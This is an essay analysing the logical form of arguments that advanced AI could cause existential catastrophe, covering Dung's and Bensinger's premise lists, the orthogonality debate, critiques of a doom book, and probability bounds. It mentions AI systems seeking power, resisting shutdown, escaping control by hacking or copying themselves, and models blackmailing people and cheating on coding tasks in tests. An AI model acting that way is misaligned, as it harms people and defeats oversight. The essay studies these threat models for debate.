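# Deductive and Probabilistic Arguments for AI Catastrophe, and How Each Can Mislead

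## Two ways of arguing that AI could end in catastrophe

Some AI researchers and philosophers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, either by killing everyone or by permanently taking control of the future away from humanity. People argue for this claim in two main ways. In the deductive framing, they state premises and present the conclusion as one that must follow. In the probabilistic framing, they identify steps or routes to catastrophe, assign a probability to each, and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate.

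The difference became public in April 2023, when the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can reason across as many subjects as people can. Chalmers already knew the subject. He had published *The Singularity* (2010), a philosophical analysis of the statistician I. J. Good's argument that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion.

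None of the answers that Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) collected in *AI #8: People Can Do Reasonable Things* included such a source. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the ruin view, replied that everyone has a different set of objections. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said that people expect ruin because of "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", not a crisp deduction, and that the evidence that counts most differs from person to person. Chalmers said he would happily settle for a complex probabilistic argument, though he worried that the weights would vary too much. Mowshowitz, who shares the fear of AI, called the replies "excuses".

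Jonathan Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, thought that Chalmers and Yudkowsky had partly talked past each other. Chalmers kept asking how the considerations fitted together, and Yudkowsky kept supplying more of them. Erhardt set out the argument in sixteen numbered statements, and admitted that not every step between them was deductively valid. That May, Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, suggested Yudkowsky's *So Far: Unfriendly AI Edition* to anyone who wanted a "pseudo-deductive argument" for organizing discussion, then gave his own version with five premises and a conclusion. He added that someone who doubted the premises were strong enough to support the conclusion might get a probabilistic argument in reply.

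More than two years later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) still complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that "there is no standard argument to respond to". They treated Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to one.

Chalmers and Bensinger each had a reasonable concern. A list of premises lets critics say exactly where they disagree. But if a person's belief rests on many small pieces of evidence, the list is a reconstruction made afterward, and refuting one premise may barely weaken the belief. The critic then thinks the believer is being evasive, while the believer thinks the critic has attacked only a summary of the evidence.

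### The claim, and the terms needed to discuss it

The claim is that someone builds AI systems far more capable than people, the systems are misaligned (they pursue goals their designers did not intend), they gain enough power to act on those goals, and people cannot stop them.

Whether those four sentences make a good argument depends on how they connect, which logicians describe with two terms. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn; she does not own a Honda; therefore she owns a Saturn. It also gives an example with false premises: all toasters are made of gold; all things made of gold are time-travel devices; therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. Both arguments are valid, because validity depends on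 the link between premises and conclusion, not on whether the premises are true.

A *sound* argument is valid and has true premises. For example, all tigers are mammals and all mammals breathe air, so all tigers breathe air. Soundness is harder to confirm than it looks. In the encyclopedia's own example, the premise that no mammals have scales leads to the conclusion that no tigers do. The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but it is unsound because pangolins are mammals with scales.

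The same entry makes the general point that a flaw in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. This applies to both sides of the AI debate, because skeptics also use deductive arguments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one of their arguments in numbered steps. It holds that AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties reduces the risk. There are already other good reasons to reduce them, so there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of AI takeover. The paper notes that the premise behind this last step is open to debate. Rejecting that premise removes one reason for ignoring takeover scenarios, but it does not show how probable they are.

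A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. When Bensinger speaks of a probabilistic update, he means that evidence has shifted someone's credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard rule, in which a person reduces to zero their credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the others in proportion until they sum to 1.

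Suppose a woman has lost her keys. Her credences are 0.5 that they are in her coat, 0.3 in the kitchen and 0.2 in the car. She searches the coat thoroughly and finds nothing, so the remaining credences scale up to 0.6 for the kitchen and 0.4 for the car. Her husband sees the same empty coat, but he started at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so he ends at 0.2 for the kitchen and 0.8 for the car. Both followed the rule, but they disagree about where to look because they started with different credences. Chalmers's worry about variable weights arises for the same reason. Two careful people can have all the same evidence about AI and still reach very different conclusions, and neither will learn why from an argument that consists of "update on all this".

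A *conditional probability* is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual definition, which in the notation P(B|A), read "the probability of B given A", is

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If it snows on 20 of 100 winter mornings and the bus is late on 15 of those 20, the probability of a late bus given snow is 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75. The probability of a late bus on a winter morning, snowy or not, may be much lower.

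Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(A) gives a rule for combining steps: the probability that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B|A). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this rule to AI and points out that the two events need not be independent. But P(B|A) must be the probability of B in a world where A has happened.

An outcome is *conjunctive* if several things must all happen for it to occur. A traveler reaches a wedding on time only if her train is punctual (0.9), she then makes her connection (0.8), and after that she finds a taxi (0.9). Her chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65, which is lower than the chance of any single step. An outcome is *disjunctive* if any one of several things is enough to cause it. A cellar floods if a pipe bursts, a drain blocks, or the river rises. If each has a 0.1 chance this year and they are independent, the cellar stays dry with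 probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and floods with probability of about 0.27, nearly three times the chance from any one cause.

The four-sentence version of the AI claim looks conjunctive when read as a story, like the trip to the wedding. Yudkowsky thinks it is much more like the cellar. In the Twitter discussion, he insisted that the argument never depends on one special pathway, because "ordinary normal roads converge on AGI ruin". Much of the disagreement over numbers comes from this difference in how people picture the problem before they estimate anything.

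### Possible, likely, and certain if built

People confuse three claims about AI catastrophe: that it is possible, that it is likely, and that it will happen if someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Each claim needs a different kind of argument.

One workable scenario is enough to show that catastrophe is possible. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes a search for one in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), an article for *Scientific American*. His three-person team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

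The team judged that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But a combination of engineered pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, if the AI could also reach the communities that would isolate themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain very potent greenhouse gases would be enough to make the planet uninhabitable. The team concluded that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but "not completely out of the realm of possibility".

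That finding is real but narrow. It rates the task as very hard without giving a probability. The difficulty depends on who attempts it, and the team did not estimate how likely an AI is to have the four things it would need: the aim of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the means to keep running without people. Vermeer doubts that probability forecasts on this subject are much use to policymakers. The test also counted only the death of every human being, which is stricter than the idea of existential catastrophe requires. A world in which people survive but have permanently lost control would have passed as safe.

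Showing that catastrophe is *likely* takes more than a single scenario, however carefully worked out, because it depends on how probable the bad outcomes are compared with all the others. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the scholarship on what might end humanity, distinguishes likelihood from possibility, noting that extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out. An argument that catastrophe is likely must address the outcomes in which people survive. It can do so with explicit numbers, as in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step estimate, or with premises that contain words such as "very likely", as in Bensinger's.

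The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional claim, which leaves open whether anyone will build it. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne analyze an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The book's title corresponds only to the second premise. Defending that premise requires evidence about what goals such systems would have and whether people could correct them in time. Forecasts of when companies will build them, or whether governments will forbid it, bear on the first premise.

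Barnett and colleagues criticize the second premise, the conditional. As they summarize the book, AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours, and once they are more powerful than humans they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares support this with parables and an analogy to evolution, and offer almost no evidence from existing systems. If this objection is right, the second premise loses its support, but the first is unaffected.

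In an invented example, Ana thinks superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal and puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.9 if anyone builds it. But she expects governments to prevent that, and puts the probability that anyone builds it this century at only 0.2. Her probability of catastrophe by this route is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Ben finds the book unconvincing and puts the conditional probability at 0.3, but he is 0.9 sure that someone will build superintelligence, so his figure is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Ben thinks catastrophe by this route is more likely than Ana does, even though she would sound more pessimistic in an argument about the book.

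Ana's 0.18 is also only a lower bound on her total. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the equivalent point about disasters. Part of the probability of an existential outcome comes through a specified AI-driven catastrophe, and the rest comes through other routes, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Anyone who leaves out the second part must explicitly assume that it is zero. If Ana thinks weaker AI has a 0.05 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in worlds where nobody builds superintelligence, she must add 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, which raises her total to 0.22.

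### When a form of argument misleads

A form of argument *misleads* when it makes readers more or less confident than its reasons justify. One can apply this standard without knowing how probable catastrophe is.

Mowshowitz describes a case of too little confidence. Skeptics say that disaster is impossible unless someone gives them an example, then find a step in the example they do not believe and stop worrying. That reaction is reasonable if the example was the only route to disaster, but if there are many routes, their doubt should lower the probability of that one and not the others. Readers can also become too confident if they accept the conditional claim "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then talk as though everyone will die, without asking how likely it is that someone builds it.

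An argument can mislead a person even when its conclusion is true. Suppose someone becomes certain that tigers have no scales because no mammals do. She is right about tigers, but her premise is false, since pangolins are mammals with scales. The argument's valid form led her to overlook the false premise, so her certainty isn't justified.

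## The case set out as premises and a conclusion, and what it leaves unstated

In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung published an argument of the kind Chalmers had asked for, with five premises and a conclusion. Lightly reworded, it runs:

- P1: By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
- P2: If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by 2100.
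- P3: If someone builds such AI by 2100, someone will build a misaligned AI with the same capability by 2100.
- P4: If someone builds a misaligned AI with that capability by 2100, at least one such AI will try to disempower humanity by 2100.
- P5: If a misaligned AI with that capability tries to disempower humanity by 2100, humanity will permanently lose power by 2100.
- Conclusion: Humanity will permanently lose power by 2100.

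P1 states the "if" part of P2, so together they imply that someone will build the AI. That result is the "if" part of P3, so it follows that there will be a misaligned AI with the same capability. P4 then implies that an AI will try to take over, and P5 implies the conclusion. Each step uses *modus ponens*, the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B". Nobody can accept all five premises and deny the conclusion without contradiction, so the argument is valid and any dispute must be about the premises.

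Dung defines disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. This includes extinction and a world in which people depend on AI as chimpanzees now depend on people, surviving only to the extent that this suits AI's plans.

Dung supports P1 mainly with the gains that companies have made by training larger models on more data. He also cites Ajeya Cotra's forecast that the computing power available for the largest training runs will grow roughly ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. He supports P2 by pointing to profit, military rivalry, and the spread of know-how until many companies and states could build such AI. P3 is true if even one of their systems is misaligned. P4 relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power and self-preservation help with almost any goal. If so, an AI with almost any misaligned goal has a reason to stop people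 from interfering.

Dung thought that the older literature, mostly blog posts and reports, gave critics no clear target and academics little reason to reply carefully. With numbered premises, someone who expects a worldwide ban can reject P2, and someone who thinks alignment will be easy can reject P3. Chalmers used Bensinger's list this way when he asked for the best support for three of its five premises. Dung also invites readers to assign probabilities to the premises, which gives a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion.

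### What "capable" and "misaligned" leave to the reader

Dung counts an AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. This is stricter than ordinary usage, in which a capable agent can sometimes fail. Under this definition, P5 amounts to the claim that if an AI would succeed by trying, and it tries, then it succeeds. Dung acknowledges that this is very close to a tautology. It isn't quite one only because an AI might make its attempt before 2100 and succeed afterward.

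So the question of whether people could fight back falls under P1, which looks like a claim about engineering, rather than P5. Anyone who believes that armies, security teams or rival AI systems would defeat every takeover attempt has to reject P1, even if they expect extremely intelligent machines by 2100. A reader who takes P1 to mean "we will build very smart AI this century" will accept it too easily.

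Suppose Mira thinks that the most powerful AI anyone could build by 2100 would have a 0.3 chance of success if it tried to take over. If "capable" only requires a real chance of success, she accepts P1 but rejects P5, because the attempt would probably fail. If "capable" has Dung's strict sense, she accepts P5, but her credence in P1 is only about 0.3. If she accepts P1 in the weak sense and P5 in the strict one, the argument no longer accounts for her doubt, and she becomes certain of a conclusion she thinks is unlikely.

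The strict sense also makes P3 harder to defend. Most of Dung's case for P3 is that alignment is difficult. But suppose the first AI capable of takeover is aligned, and its owners use it to guard against the others. Developers then produce dozens of misaligned systems, any of which the guardian would defeat. By Dung's definition, none of those systems is capable of disempowering humanity, so P3 is false even though alignment has failed dozens of times. Dung finds this scenario relatively unlikely because it would require alignment to be fairly easy, methods to carry over from weaker systems without dangerous trials, the first developer to be responsible, and that developer's AI to be able to stop the rest. Those doubts are reasonable, but they partly concern the balance of power between AI systems, which is not part of P3.

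Dung defines "capable" strictly but "misaligned" broadly. An AI is misaligned if it fails to try to do what its designers want, which covers an assistant that flatters its users as well as one that plans a coup. This breadth makes P3 easier to accept and P4 harder. Dung's inference from misalignment to attempted takeover assumes that the AI is a strong optimizer, a system that pursues a fixed set of final goals and takes any action that serves them. People have competing drives, and many would decline to rule the world because they dislike attention. Dung concedes that if AIs turn out to have similarly mixed drives, nobody can cleanly infer that they will seek power. But Dung replies that current training methods, which reward a system for scoring well on a set measure, seem to favor strong optimizers. This empirical claim about training is not among the five premises.

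The argument has one more unstated condition, which is that no nuclear war or similar disaster halts technological progress. Dung mentions this possibility while defending P1 but doesn't estimate its chance. Dung suggests that readers without a view of their own treat the whole argument, including the conclusion, as conditional on no such disruption. The conclusion then becomes that AI will disempower humanity by 2100 unless some other disaster stops AI development first.

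### "Strong default" and "very likely"

Bensinger's version, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, has hedges in its premises. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. In shortened form, the premises are:

1. Instrumental pressures: as a strong default, without alignment breakthroughs, a STEM-level AGI that understands its situation and does not value human survival for its own sake will want to kill everyone if it can.
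2. Value loading: as a strong default, without alignment breakthroughs, STEM-level AGI will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. High early capabilities: as a strong default, without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will scale up early STEM-level AGI until it understands its situation and is able to kill everyone.
4. Conditional ruin: if such breakthroughs very likely won't come before STEM-level AGI, then, given the three claims above, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone.
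5. Inadequacy: such breakthroughs very likely won't come in time.

The argument concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans. This follows in one step because premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 meet every condition in the premise called "conditional ruin". But "conditional ruin" simply states the inference as an assumption. Without it, the argument is invalid, since no rule of logic determines how several strong defaults combine. Adding a premise of this kind can make any argument valid. For example, "The sky is gray, so it will rain" becomes valid with the premise "if the sky is gray, it will rain", but all the doubt about the forecast then becomes doubt about that premise.

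Suppose "strong default" and "very likely" both mean 0.9, and that each of the four claims besides "conditional ruin" has that probability given the ones before it. The probability that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which few people would call very likely. If the phrases mean 0.97, the result is about 0.89. The wording is consistent with either value. Other routes to ruin could raise either result, but the premises do not describe them. "Pseudo-deductive", the label Bensinger gave to Yudkowsky's earlier argument, also fits this one, because its logic is deductive but its conclusion is a probability of unstated size.

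Bensinger's own breakdown shows that some premises contain several claims of different strength. The premise about instrumental pressures contains three. The first two are that STEM-level AGIs will pursue goals, and that killing everyone would serve most goals if there were an easy and reliable way to do it. Bensinger notes that these imply only that the least careful developers are likely to build something dangerous. The third claim, which Bensinger calls much stronger, is that even the most safety-conscious developers will fail to remove the danger from an AI powerful enough to protect the world from other AIs. A critic might reject this claim while accepting the first two.

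The value-loading premise covers a similar range, from the modest claim that AI won't share human values if nobody tries to instill them, to the bolder claim that developers who try will fail to instill even the limited goals needed for safety. Evidence for the modest claim is not evidence for the bolder one.

Bensinger usually calls AGI "early" if someone builds it within five years of the moment when a developer correctly recognizes that it could have a working STEM-level system within a year. The third premise is therefore partly a forecast about speed. Someone who expects the same disaster, but only after twenty years of careful work with such systems, disagrees with the argument as stated.

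### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine a much shorter argument, which they call the standard one. Its first premise, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that "any level of intelligence can go with any goals." The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

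They charge that the argument equivocates, meaning it uses one word in two senses. For example, someone might argue that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. Both premises are true if "light" refers to weight in the first and color in the second, but then they don't support the conclusion, which is false because crows have dark feathers.

Müller and Cannon think the word "intelligence" also changes meaning within the argument. When people imagine a superintelligence escaping control, they have in mind *general* intelligence, like ours but far better at almost everything. When they accept that any intelligence can have any goal, they have in mind *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. But a generally intelligent mind could also think about whether its ends were worth having.

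Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. A person raised to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up. People do sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones, so a mind that greatly exceeds ours should be able to as well. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim looks doubtful. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, plays far better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. Suppose a Go program did learn enough about the world to think of robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also consider whether winning at Go matters.

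Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI can reflect on its final goal, but the only standard it has for judging that goal is the goal itself. If an AI that wants paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will judge the two goals by which leads to more paperclips. Usually that means keeping its current goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts the new goal, and offers to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it does. The first AI then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. An AI can therefore reflect on its goals and even change them without becoming any kinder.

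Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be less likely than a fool to believe it. Similarly, it could consider whether killing everyone is bad. If "bad" just means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it would correctly conclude that killing everyone is not bad, other things equal.

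This reply assumes that no moral truth would change how the machine acts. Häggström argues that the reply fails only if moral truths exist independently of anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He calls these conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that they all hold but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that part of his case is circular because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal. Even if the conditions hold, they might not save humanity. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace people with something that feels more of it.

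Müller and Cannon's paper also drew objections in an online discussion that one of the authors started, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. A commenter who believes in moral truth granted that an AI might work out that making paperclips is wrong, but asked why knowing this would change its behavior. Another objected to the word "would" in the singularity claim, because most people who worry about AI think only that it *could* escape control. One of the authors agreed that "would" was meant as "definitely", and that the argument perhaps did not need a claim that strong.

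With those changes, the argument can be repaired along these lines:

1. People could build AI so good at achieving goals that they could not control it.
2. Any AI that good at achieving goals could have a final goal that human survival obstructs, and could keep that goal after reflecting on it.
3. An uncontrollable AI with such a goal could cause an existential catastrophe by pursuing it.
4. Therefore, AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

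The second premise has to be about the same AI as the first. A die can show a six or a one, but not both in a single throw. Müller and Cannon doubted whether one machine could have both the power and the fixed goal, and the repaired version includes that possibility as an explicit premise. They can still reject the premise, but they can no longer say the argument is invalid.

The repair weakens the conclusion to a "could". Häggström reads the original conclusion in much the same way, as saying that the probability is above zero. His own estimate is around 10% for the next hundred years, but that number doesn't come from the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is easily mistaken for a claim about probability. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* discusses a formulation by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who probably meant that few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible.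 His wording reads more naturally as the claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. If that were true, friendly AI would be a rare accident. But we can't infer from a combination being possible how often engineers who are trying to avoid it will produce it.

To get from "could" to "probably", the argument needs a premise about the goals that real training produces, such as Dung's P3 or Bensinger's premise about value loading. Neither argument depends on a shift in the meaning of "intelligence". Dung's premises refer to what an AI could accomplish, and Dung grants that such an AI might reason about ethics better than people do while having no ethical goals.

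### What the book's title leaves out

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits conditions that the book's argument includes. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the full claim, which is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything remotely like the present understanding of AI. Someone who expects researchers to find very different methods before anyone builds superintelligence can accept the full claim and reject the title.

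If a superintelligence turned out to be harmless, the phrase "remotely like" would also let a defender of the book say that its builders must have understood AI much better than people did in 2025. To prevent that, the authors would have to say in advance which changes in method are big enough that the claim no longer applies.

Kraus identifies three questions that the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superintelligence. The book's argument in effect needs a premise about each, and the third is the easiest to miss. The book illustrates its case with a story about Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. In the story, Sable's developers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when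 a plague spreads for years. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic. The story can illustrate a danger just by being possible, but the conclusion that "everyone dies" must also hold if people are more alert than the characters in the story.

Other readers complained that the book doesn't argue for the near-certainty its title conveys. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog called its authors overconfident. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that this misunderstands the book, and also criticized the blogger for multiplying probabilities across stages. According to Harms, the book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. He says the authors' confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none, which a short introductory book cannot pass on. He thinks a non-expert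 who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has probably made a mistake.

One commenter, who had also reviewed the book, agreed that no short book could justify so much confidence. But the commenter thought the title gave readers good reason to expect an explanation of why catastrophe was almost certain, and suggested the authors should have admitted in the introduction that they couldn't give all their reasons.

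Harms's distinction is real, since someone can argue for a conclusion without saying how confident to be in it. But the book's claim allows no exceptions, so arguing for it means ruling out every plausible way for people to survive. If Harms is right, the authors may have good reasons for their confidence, but the book doesn't give readers enough of them. Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Even if that figure is right, a reader who adopts it because of the book has been misled.

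### Whether the premises can be tested

Barnett and colleagues' more basic objection is that the book's theory makes no predictions anyone can check before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendly behavior reveals little about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would make a coworker's homemade cookies suspicious. Someone could bring cookies to the office for many reasons, including to poison everyone, but nobody should take the poisoning possibility seriously without specific evidence.

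Barnett and colleagues also reject the evidence that the book's online appendix does offer, which includes AI models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and spouting antisemitism. The appendix presents these as signs of "alien drives". They point out that all three are familiar human behavior.

Barnett and colleagues also criticize the book's analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left them wanting other things, such as ice cream. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think this makes it more like learning within a human brain, and a child's upbringing predicts their values fairly well. They also doubt that people will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence.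 They expect a long stage between helpless AI and unstoppable AI, in which AI is roughly as hard to control as Microsoft is now and people can still correct mistakes.

Some readers of the essay replied that certain dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so their absence from weaker ones proves little. They thought a logical argument about a future technology is legitimate without direct evidence. Another reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish desires would also be dangerous.

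On the "alien goals" theory, training gives AI strange goals that it will act on only once it is powerful, while on the "trained goals" theory, training mostly gives AI the goals its developers want. Suppose the probability that today's chatbots behave well most of the time is 0.95 under "alien goals" and 0.99 under "trained goals". Someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 in each and then sees chatbots behaving well should lower their credence in "alien goals" to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99), or about 0.49. The readers who replied are right that good behavior barely counts against a theory that predicted it, but it doesn't support that theory either. A valid argument supports its conclusion only as well as its premises are supported, so the premise that training produces alien goals still needs evidence from elsewhere, such as experiments on how training shapes goals.

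### The hidden premises of skeptics

Unstated premises are common on every side of this debate. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI's risks from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Two models separately broke down each guest's reasoning into premises and conclusions, and a third reconciled their results. The models supplied missing premises on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% depended on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated.

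Speakers stated about 91% of their factual premises, but left unstated about a third of their claims about cause and effect, 40% of their definitions and 42% of their value judgments. Two human reviewers accepted without reservation 196 of the 200 chains they checked. But a supplied premise is a reconstruction, and the speaker might have filled the gap differently.

The investor Marc Andreessen, one of the skeptics, argues that the case for existential risk is unfounded speculation. In the version that Koçak and colleagues extracted, he says that it offers no testable hypotheses and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also calls it contradictory, because it requires an AI clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to follow a bad rule blindly. Even if the case is untestable, it could still be true. The models had to supply the premise that AI destroying humanity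 is an extraordinary claim. That premise is in dispute, since someone who expects AI to become more powerful than people may think it extraordinary to assume that all will go well. The charge of contradiction also needs an unstated premise, that a clever enough mind would reject a bad goal. Müller and Cannon suggested this, and Häggström denied it.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the risks are manageable. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with developers adding safeguards as they go, much as engineers made jet engines safe over decades. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Koçak and colleagues compare the two arguments and find that the men disagree mainly about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun's comparison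 with jet engines assumes that people could recover. Engineers were able to learn from crashes because the people who weren't on board survived. Yampolskiy's argument also has a gap, because the lack of a guarantee does not by itself make a catastrophe likely. For example, no one can guarantee permanent safety from asteroids, but a catastrophic impact isn't likely just for that reason.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs three skeptical arguments from the popular press. One is that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. This assumes that attention to one problem comes at the expense of the other, but the paper cites evidence that interest in AI's present harms has held steady or grown. The argument is also about the effects of discussing existential risk, so a skeptic would need a further premise to use it as a reason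 for doubting that AI could cause catastrophe.

Another argument is that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human frailty. The paper offers a possible counterexample, in which research groups each act sensibly but their combined results are dangerous. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. But if every mistake that leads to disaster counts as frailty, the premise is true by definition, and the advice to reduce frailty amounts to advice to avoid disasters. On the other side, Dung's definition of "capable" similarly protects one premise from objection by leaving the real question to another premise.

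The remaining argument is that people will pass several checkpoints on the way to disaster and can stop at any of them. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the simplest version, which is that people shouldn't build a doomsday computer if it would be dangerous. This shows at most that people *can* prevent catastrophe. To conclude that they *will*, a skeptic must also assume that developers will recognize a dangerous system before they finish it, and that everyone able to build one will agree not to. The paper gives reason to doubt both assumptions, noting that no leading lab joined the six-month pause in AI development that an open letter called for in 2023.

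The paper's case against the later checkpoints, such as switching the machine off, is weaker. It relies on the definition of superintelligence as an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain, and infers that such a machine could get past any obstacle by hacking, persuading people or copying itself. If a machine fits that definition, the off switch probably won't help. But a skeptic may doubt that the first dangerous AI will fit it, and defining superintelligence this way doesn't show that it will.

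## What a valid argument shows when its premises are uncertain

Most readers won't be certain of every premise in an argument like Dung's, so they need to know how confident to be in the conclusion when they are only fairly confident in each premise.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, introduces the problem with a story about a student, John, who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. He then meets Bright, who says he is on his way to an appointment, and infers that Dullard will be lecturing. When his friend Mary asks how he can be sure of his premises, John admits that the notice could be wrong or Bright could be lying. Mary replies that either mistake would undermine his conclusion, so the conclusion can go wrong in more ways than either premise alone.

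Mary's more extreme example is a lottery with a million tickets. For each ticket, the premise that it will lose is almost certain. Together, these million premises validly imply that no ticket will win, which is almost certainly false. So although a valid argument with true premises must have a true conclusion, one whose premises are each highly probable can still have a very improbable conclusion.

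### How low the conclusion can go

A valid argument still puts a limit on how improbable its conclusion can be. If C is the conclusion, there are two ways for C to be true: either all the premises are true as well, or C is true even though some premise is false. So

P(C) = P(all premises true) + P(C true but some premise false).

The first term doesn't need to mention C, because in a valid argument C is true whenever all the premises are. The second term cannot be negative. Therefore

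P(C) ≥ P(all premises true).

A reader often has a credence in each premise of an argument but no clear idea of how likely the premises are to be true together. Even so, if the argument is valid, the uncertainty of its conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, where a claim's *uncertainty* is 1 minus its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces this rule, which the philosopher Ernest Adams emphasized, to a 1966 proof by Patrick Suppes.

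If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. The probability that at least one premise is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each is false, because the sum counts any overlap more than once.

Edgington illustrates the rule with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid end to end, the matches would measure 1.7, so to fit lengthwise in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. The matches stand for two premises, and the overlap for the cases in which both are true. If John is 99% sure of each of his two premises, he should be at least 98% sure that Dullard is lecturing.

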